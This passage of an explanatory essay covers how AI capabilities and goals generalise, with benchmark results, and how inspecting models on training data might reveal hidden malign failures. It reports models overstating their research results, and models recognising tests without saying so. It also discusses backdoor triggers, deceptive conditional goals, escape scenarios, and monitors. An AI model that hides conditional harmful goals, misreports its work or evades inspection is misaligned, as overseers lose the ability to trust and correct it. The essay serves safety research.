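After a thousand successes, the chance of failing the next task is about 0.1%, but only if that task comes from the same collection. A broad range of tasks therefore doesn't remove the problem of distribution shift, which now applies to tasks instead of inputs.

Real models' abilities are also uneven. Reed notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that few people in 2016 would have predicted a system that could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but consistently lose at noughts and crosses.

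The other definition goes back to a 2019 paper by the computer scientist François Chollet, who proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He created the ARC-AGI tests for this purpose. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines artificial general intelligence in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Chollet argues that training a system specifically for many tasks doesn't make it general, because a general system can solve any new task unaided.

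A system with this kind of intelligence can handle unfamiliar tasks by definition, provided it gets a chance to learn. It is still unclear whether training produces such a system, and how wide a range of tasks it could learn. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learner is efficient at every conceivable task, so it is sensible to ask only for skills that people can acquire. A model's ability to learn from its prompt is itself a skill acquired in training. In Kwon and colleagues' simplified transformer, that skill extended to new mixtures of the factors that had affected the outputs in training, but not to any other factors. An efficient learner can therefore learn tasks very different from those it has practised, but the kinds of learning it has practised may still limit it.

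### Why general ability might carry over

Some alignment researchers expect capabilities to generalise well because general ability lowers almost any loss. Developers rarely know exactly which behaviour their training rewards, since the data contain errors and the model may find strategies that nobody considered. If a developer meant to train a model on weather records but accidentally used Spanish Wikipedia, the model would learn little about weather, but it would still get better at finding patterns. A model also has to become cleverer to earn reward by fooling a good grader.

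Narrow routines lower the loss too, so the argument also needs a reason for training to prefer a general method. One possible reason is length. Suppose a separate routine for each of K tasks takes r bits, while a general method takes g bits plus another s bits to adapt it to each task. The general method is shorter overall if

g + Ks < Kr, or K > g/(r − s)

If g is 10,000, r is 500 and s is 100, the general method is shorter for more than 25 tasks. A learner that prefers short descriptions would then learn separate routines if trained on three tasks, and the general method if trained on thirty. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues' letter models, which were trained on only three pairs of operations, failed on the fourth. The calculation doesn't show that gradient descent finds the general method, or that the method works on tasks unlike the K in training.

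The same researchers also argue that a capable agent notices its own mistakes. Suppose that most of the logarithm problems in a model's training data happened to have answers beginning with 2, and the model picked up a habit of guessing 2 as the first digit. Later it uses a logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The program crashes, or its results make no physical sense. The model traces the fault to the logarithm and recalculates it without guessing the first digit, so the developers never had to anticipate the error.

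The effect on long tasks can be large. Let e be the probability of a mistake at each step, d the probability that the model notices and repairs the mistake, and T the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

(1 − e(1 − d))ᵀ

If a model has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps and never corrects itself, it succeeds 0.6% of the time. If it corrects 90% of its mistakes, it succeeds 61% of the time, and if it corrects 99%, it succeeds 95% of the time. A model can therefore have many small flaws from training and still be reliable, if it corrects nearly all of its mistakes.

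But d depends on the situation as well as on the model. A proof checker rejects a bad step at once, whereas a negotiator may never find out that a move was bad. A model that checks its work against the false belief that caused a mistake won't notice the mistake. The model also has to be competent enough to start with, because an agent confused about everything can't tell which beliefs to revise.

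The argument also doesn't apply to goals. Suppose developers try to teach a model kindness, but their raters slightly prefer flattery, and the model comes to value seeming kind and making people depend on it. If the model later notices this desire, it will judge the desire by the values it already has, with no clear evidence of a mistake like a program crashing. It could correct itself towards the values its developers intended if it wanted to have them, but training would first have to instil that wish. In goal misgeneralisation, self-correction can make matters worse, because the model gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

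### Good at what it practises

Reed defends the opposite view in an essay from May 2026, while warning readers that its claims are "bombastic". Reed argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence in every field, because models become good at what they practise and companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. As evidence, Reed points to how developers build reinforcement learning tasks. Mechanize, a company that makes such tasks, says one engineer spends a week on each task to fix one observed weakness in a leading model. Reed suggests that nobody would need to fix weaknesses one at a time if training on a few tasks generalised widely.

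Reed rejects the common reply that future models will learn from much less data, arguing that for most tasks the relevant data don't exist, so even a thousandfold gain in efficiency wouldn't help. For example, the internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a company, but few step-by-step records of anybody doing it. Reed compares training on advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

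Reed gives two reasons to doubt that developers could simulate the missing experience. First, AI researchers in a data centre couldn't tell whether a simulation had taught a real skill, because test scores can rise without the skill improving. For example, human maintainers would reject almost half of the program changes that pass the automatic grading of SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Second, some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people make their choices. Reed also applies the first objection to continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, arguing that researchers need a varied supply of real problems to find out which learning method is best.

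Reed's claim is much stronger than Christiano's, which requires only that training exercised the parts behind a skill. Reed's requires practice at something close to the whole task. A model trained on no records of people raising money may still have practised arithmetic, persuasion and planning in other settings. The two views differ over how much more a new task requires. The controlled experiments give Reed some support, because practising parts often failed to teach models to combine them. But some models solved deeper problems than any they had trained on, and some became better at language after practising on coloured grids. One reader of the essay objected that generalisation can improve suddenly after long training, so even if it has been piecemeal so far, it may not stay that way.

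### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the most direct test of efficient learning. It puts an agent into small turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the games, but every leading AI model scored below 1% at launch. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% in the 160 runs covered by The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

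In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to the model. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning its moves. The table combines GPT-6 Astra's scores with those of later models from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

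| Model | Standard software | Adapted software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The two kinds of software differ in what the agent can remember. The standard version carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the adapted version also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses older material when the record grows long. Memory was already affecting results in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both memory settings on. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the change raised that model's score on the public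 games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official software had been discarding the model's reasoning after every action, so some of the early failures came from poor memory rather than an inability to handle new rules.

An agent can also learn these games without any change to its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it can consult later. The system runs on a single graphics card without internet access, and its best version scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Christiano's claim covers the system's skills at guessing, testing and recording, but not what it learns about a particular game.

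These results count strongly against the view that models can act intelligently only in familiar situations, but the games may be more familiar than they look. Each hidden game has its own rules, but developers have had public examples since March and could have trained their models on similar games. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concluded in January that the knowledge covered in training still limited the reasoning of leading models. In the older ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and must apply the same rule to a new grid. The best competition score on the hidden puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Nobody would call such a small model generally intelligent, so specialised practice can produce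 a good score on these puzzles.

Chollet and colleagues also describe the refinement loop, in which a system uses feedback to repeatedly improve its solution to one puzzle, as the main advance of 2025. This kind of self-correction suits these puzzles because the system can check a proposed rule against each puzzle's worked examples.

Games that take hours are a harder test. Epoch AI, a research group, had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times each. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't improve over 30 games and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. People may also need dozens of games to master it, but they improve as they play.

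Successive models can improve quickly even when no single model learns from experience. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This is a clear gain in intelligence on the breadth definition, but it may not be on Chollet's, because the improvement could have come from training between versions. The Earthborne Rangers result may also be out of date, since GPT-5.5 was one of the models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

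### Unfamiliar programming languages

Programming lets researchers change how familiar a task is while keeping the underlying problem the same. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five obscure languages. The obscure languages can express any algorithm that Python can, but programmers rarely use them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of symbols read in several directions, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play. The code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects labelled Python and 11 labelled Shakespeare.

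The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the best result was nine of the 80 problems (11.2%), although the prompt included full documentation. GPT-5.4 achieved this in Befunge-98 when it could see the errors and try up to five times, compared with 2.5% at the first attempt. Three solved examples added only 0.8 percentage points on average. In Whitespace, whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, no model solved any problem under any method. Feedback wasn't enough for self-correction here, because the models knew too little of the language to use the error messages.

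This is good evidence that those models were poor at learning a new language from a manual, but unfamiliarity is less clearly the cause. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that the languages were made awkward on purpose, and the number of projects in a language poorly predicts its score. Whitespace had 125 projects and a score of zero, while Befunge-98 had 86 projects and the best score of the five. Brainfuck, which has only eight commands, had 2,028 projects and a best score of 6.2%. The models were also tightly limited, since none of the five methods gave them a general programming environment in which they could have written a translator from Python.

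The tests used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models that newer ones have since overtaken. Because progress on ARC-AGI-3 was so fast in 2026, the gap Sharma and Chopra found may already be much smaller.

### New theorems and new methods

AI has produced mathematical results that could not have been in any training text. Faisal mentions two proofs from 2026. One, by OpenAI, concerns the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force. The other, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude, is of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, so OpenAI was puzzled when the model did badly on ARC-AGI-3.

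The answers were new, but the kind of work may have been very familiar to the models. Training data contain many proofs, and because computers can check formal proofs automatically, developers can let models practise on a huge scale. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize organisers described the year's results similarly, as evidence that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about fields where models have had little practice or can't check their work. The practice doesn't make the proofs any less intelligent, since human mathematicians also practise for years before they prove anything important.

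Models have had much less impressive results in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The withheld method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. They also overstated their results, so they failed to correct themselves even though they could test their ideas.

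One withheld method is a small sample, and the comparison is demanding because a successful published method is what remains after many other ideas have failed. But an experiment by Prime Intellect, an AI company, suggests the same thing. The company cut agents off from the internet and had them improve a training procedure. Some models chose and ran their experiments much better than others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test for what it calls the "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

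Ordinary office work bears more directly on Reed's argument. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later round that included those two newer models. Again, no model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. GPT-6 Astra could therefore outperform most people in unfamiliar games and still fall short at routine work.

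Practice and feedback could each explain this pattern. Models have had plenty of both in mathematics and probably less in office work. AI research is in between, since models have read a lot about it but experiments are slow and their results noisy. To separate the two explanations, researchers need tasks that give clear feedback but that models have had little practice with. ARC-AGI-3 came close when it was new, and models failed at it until later models had better memory. If those later models had no special practice with such games, their success supports the self-correction argument, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the training data.

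### Humans as a precedent

Natural selection shaped the human brain in environments without algebra, aircraft or writing, yet people can do algebra, build aircraft and write. At least one optimisation process has therefore produced abilities that work far outside the conditions in which they developed. This is compatible with Christiano's claim, because planning, imitation and causal reasoning presumably helped our ancestors survive.

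Humans also show how skills can adapt to new circumstances while goals stay the same. Adrenaline helps a person escape from a tiger but not pass a mathematics exam, so people who want to do well in exams learn to calm themselves. Sexual desire used to lead reliably to children. With contraception it often doesn't, but few people regard this as a fault they ought to correct. People adjust their abilities because doing so helps them achieve their goals, but they have no particular reason to change those goals to match what evolution selected for.

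How far this applies to AI depends on what corresponds to training in humans. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify one by one, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning during life. If we compare a trained model with an adult brain, calculus is in-distribution for the brain, because people who can do calculus have practised it for years.

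Alternatively, we can compare training with evolution, and learning during life with what a model picks up after training from its prompt and files. People then seem to generalise extraordinarily well, but they have decades to learn, and their brains keep changing throughout. A deployed model usually has fixed weights and much less time. People also inherit books, tools and teachers, without which nobody would get from counting to calculus in a lifetime.

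Humans are also a selected example. Of the millions of species evolution has produced, only the one that builds aircraft can ask why it generalises so widely. Humans prove that such wide generalisation is possible, but we can't infer from them how often optimisation produces it. Some of the differences between human evolution and AI training favour AI. Developers can deliberately choose varied training data and copy everything a model has learned into its successor, whereas children aren't born with their parents' knowledge.

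People may also generalise less well than they seem to, because they rarely leave the conditions they are used to. Reed describes spending weeks on strategy for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours, and finding the plans useless by about the fifth minute.

### Plans that rely on generalisation

Many plans for making AI safe depend on a model generalising in some way, though nobody has explained why it would. For example, developers can reward good behaviour only where they can recognise it, and they hope the model behaves equally well elsewhere. Similarly, some researchers train one model to describe another's internal activity in words. They can train it only on questions whose answers they already know, but they need it for questions they can't answer any other way.

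Some alignment researchers therefore think such a plan should avoid the unexplained step, need less unexplained generalisation than its rivals, or include experiments that test the step until people understand it well. This rule is useful because the optimistic case doesn't cover these plans. Self-correction works on capabilities that are tested in the real world, but safety plans mostly rely on honesty or good intentions in situations where nobody can check.

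Critics of the rule reply that a strict version would have ruled out language models, since nobody could fully explain why training on enough text would generalise as far as it has. Forecasts of rapid AI progress often contain a similar unexplained step. These are good reasons not to reject every plan that depends on generalisation, but we still need to measure it. Epoch AI's experiment suggests one way to do this when a model can't look up the right answer. The testers withheld a method they already knew to be good, so they could measure how close the models came to it and catch the models overstating their results.

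## What the claim allows when inspecting a model for dangerous failures

Christiano made the claim to support a way of finding dangerous failures before they happen. If training exercised the machinery behind a malign failure, an inspector can study that machinery on ordinary training data, without testing every possible input. He later called this important for any hope that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can catch failures outside the training distribution.

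Besides the stronger premise that training exercised the skill itself, the inference assumes that the inspector can tell what the machinery does.

### The alien mathematicians

In Christiano's story, aliens breed humans to do mathematics, and several generations of selection remove everyone who fails to solve the problems faithfully. The aliens would then learn nothing new by setting a million more problems, because humans who love mathematics and humans who fear execution give the same answers.

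Suppose the aliens can also read thoughts. They notice that during every problem, even a routine one, the human thinks about what happens to people who refuse and checks whether the door is locked. It always has been, so no human has ever tried to leave, and the human works only out of fear of punishment. The aliens can therefore learn from an ordinary working day that the human's cooperation is conditional, without leaving the door open.

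The aliens would still not know everything that could count as a chance to escape. A human who watches the door might also take advantage of a power cut or a sympathetic guard. The aliens also would not know what the human would do after escaping. Hiding in the hills and sabotaging the spaceship both require planning, which the human already uses for mathematics.

In a harder version of the story, the humans have never thought of escaping, but would want to if they understood their situation. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls the AI equivalent "suboptimality alignment", where a model behaves well only because of a gap in its reasoning, and more information or time to think would make it deceptive. Such a model doesn't yet check for an open door, so an inspector would find no such check.

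### What training data can reveal

A simple model of a malign failure has a planner P, a check c and two goals:

action = P(x, G₀) if c(x) = 0

action = P(x, G₁) if c(x) = 1

G₀ is the goal that produces good behaviour and G₁ is a harmful one. The check returns 0 on every training input x, so G₁ never affects an action in training. The planner runs throughout training, so an inspector has plenty of chances to study it. The check runs too, but it is easy to overlook because its output never changes. G₁ itself may be very small. If it is just G₀ with a minus sign, it needs almost no machinery of its own.

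An inspector who finds the check can force it to 1 on an ordinary input and see what the planner does. Feucht and colleagues did something similar when they moved internal activity from a sum into a question about months. Forcing the check could reveal the harmful goal without the real trigger. The result might still mislead, because the harmful action also depends on the real situation, and the forced state may be one the model would never enter by itself.

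Recording a model's activity on training data is often not enough to show what guides its behaviour, so an inspector may also need to alter that activity. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, the coin was always beside the right-hand wall, so any activity that accompanied the coin also accompanied the wall. An inspector could find out which one guided the agent by erasing the network's internal representation of the coin and checking whether the agent still ran to the right.

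### Describing a trigger instead of producing it

It is often much easier to recognise a condition than to produce an input that meets it. With one multiplication, a computer can check a proposed factorisation of RSA-2048, the number in Christiano's example of a trigger that no search could find. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops a suggestion of Christiano's that avoids this problem. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges how the model would behave in it. If α is the condition described, the chance of unacceptable behaviour on an input in deployment is at least

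P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α)

The overseer can estimate P(α) from knowledge of the world, but has to estimate the other probability by looking inside the model, because nobody can produce the input. According to the essay, useful tools would show what the model knows, which factors most affect its decisions, what objective guides any search it carries out, and how it would behave in situations nobody can construct.

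The overseer can distrust every model by default and approve only those it understands well enough, so it doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous. The difficulty is then finding a model that is both useful and transparent enough to be approved, which the essay treats as probably the most demanding condition. The essay concludes that developers are unlikely to get any meaningful guarantee without tools for looking inside models.

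### Limits of the inference

Christiano's argument doesn't cover benign failures, because they come from a lack of skill. A translation program trained on contracts may fail on a love letter without containing any machinery for failing on love letters. An inspector would have to know what the letter requires and notice that the program lacks it to predict the failure.

Christiano also sees very little hope of detecting arbitrary backdoors (hidden behaviours tied to a trigger) before anyone has seen an example of the trigger.

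Even for malign failures, inspectors can use the claim to decide where to look, but they may not understand what they find. Rohin Shah's doubt that transparency can give a guarantee therefore still applies.

Developers can also make an inspection tool less useful by selecting models with it. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous and a tool detects 18 of them, with no false alarms. If the developers discard those 18, only two of the remaining 82 models are dangerous. But the tool can't detect those two, so a second inspection with it will find nothing. Christiano warned that many rounds of selection might remove the failures people can understand and leave the others. Developers who doubt their methods should therefore treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the problem away and carrying on.

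### Has anyone found a failure in advance?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have found that the mechanism behind a later malign failure was already active on the training data of a large, ordinarily trained model, though some studies have tested parts of this idea.

The most direct test is by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of transformers on simple artificial tasks where several rules fit the training distribution perfectly but gave different answers outside it. They then used only in-distribution data to examine the models' attention patterns, which show where in the input each attention head gets its information. From these patterns, they successfully predicted which rule each model would follow out of distribution.

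However, when the researchers switched off the components behind the patterns, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. An inspector could therefore forecast a failure correctly but misunderstand its cause, and removing the suspicious pattern might make the failure more likely. The researchers also had hundreds of similar models to compare, whereas someone inspecting a leading commercial model may have only one.

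Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to dangerous behaviour in large models. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code, begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links this to a feature, or pattern of activity inside the model, that the researchers called the "toxic persona". The feature became more active as the share of incorrect code or health information in the fine-tuning data increased, and the increase in activity was present even when only 5% of the data was incorrect. When the researchers trained the misalignment away, the feature's activity changed in line with the model's misalignment scores. They suggest the feature could help identify suspicious training data.

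If so, developers might notice the source of a broad failure before the failure itself. But this case is easier than the aliens', because the training data contained visibly bad examples. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) notes that the data sets used to cause emergent misalignment are typically synthetic, so the role of naturally occurring data remains unclear.

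Inspection may also help with some benign failures, although Christiano's argument does not cover them. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes a method for predicting whether a model will answer an unfamiliar problem correctly. Researchers first identify the mechanism that the model uses to solve familiar problems correctly, then check whether it uses the same mechanism on the unfamiliar one. They tested the method on five tasks. It can warn users about a particular answer, but it needs the unfamiliar input, so it can't reveal in advance which inputs the model will get wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

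### The tools in 2026

Christiano's plan would be easiest to carry out with a full account of a model's machinery, but such an account has proved difficult to obtain, and leading research teams have moved away from seeking one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediately practical problems. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

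Another reason is that developers can learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has had more success translating internal activity into text. It uses monitors based on such tools in its live systems, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

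One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. One copy, V, learns to turn h, a vector of the model's internal activity, into a written description, and the other, R, learns to rebuild the vector from that description. Training reduces the difference between h and the rebuilt vector, R(V(h)), so the researchers don't need to know the right description in advance, as they would if they trained a model on questions with known answers.

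Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truthful description, because the training doesn't explicitly reward truthfulness. However, the descriptions became more informative during training, and the researchers checked important findings with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model took its situation to be a test but did not mention this in its output. The aliens wanted to know this kind of thing because a model that can recognise a test could behave well only when it detects one, though the finding does not show that Claude did so.

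An interpretability tool can itself fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, expresses the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", but only if its analysis also holds outside the distribution used to develop the tools. The features in the study were learned from text alone, yet they also responded sensibly to images, which the researchers called very preliminary evidence. Inspecting a model on its training data reduces the risk of failure, because developers can build the tools on the same data, but a monitor that has to detect when a condition changes can't avoid the risk.

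### Estimating the probability of an unseen disaster

The Alignment Research Center takes a more mathematical approach and tries to estimate the probability of failures that nobody has seen. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this on transformers with one, two or four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next token, with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero. The researchers ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities.

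One group of methods searched for inputs that made the event more likely, then corrected for the search. If a method drew inputs from a distribution q instead of the original distribution p, it counted each occurrence with weight

p(x)/q(x)

An input that the search made a thousand times more common therefore counted for a thousandth as much. Another method used only ordinary inputs. It split the model's final internal state on each input into two uncorrelated components, assumed they were independent, and recombined components from different inputs. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate was the share of combinations that would produce the rare token.

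This use of ordinary activity resembles Christiano's inference, but searching for inputs gave better estimates in the experiments. Wu and Hilton are still interested in using ordinary activity because a search can fail completely. For example, no one can feasibly find an input that makes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, give a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate if its outputs are treated as random. The experiments covered only single tokens and inputs whose tokens were independent, which is far from a model carrying out a harmful plan. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues the work with another method based on internal activity, which measures the risk but does not defend against it.

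*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no sample inputs. The method starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution of activity, including its averages, its correlations and some of its departures from a bell curve. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities as low as roughly one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no examples of an event that rare.

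However, the networks had random weights, and the method has good guarantees only for such networks. Training gives weights the structure that makes a model intelligent, so the method does not yet apply to the models Christiano's claim is about. Wu and colleagues expect that extending it to trained networks will probably require access to the training process.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is a personal account, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), of how the parts of its research might fit together. Developers would watch training, record each new structure as it forms in the weights, and use the record to improve an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. They would then train the model to lower that estimate. One reason to watch training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals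 no more than its inputs and outputs do. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless.

The same account sets a stricter standard than Christiano's original suggestion of looking at behaviour on training data. Under this standard, an inspector may never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, even for a single component. For example, if two neurons are active together on a hundred inputs, the inspector may not conclude that they usually are. A component that ran throughout training might do something different afterwards, so the inspector has to understand how its weights produce its behaviour.

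Much of this plan is still unsolved. The researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use structure in this way, and has spent little time on realistic input data. An optional part of the plan, mechanistic anomaly detection, would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. This would directly address the problem with the aliens, whose mathematicians give correct answers out of fear. But nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on why models perform well at all.
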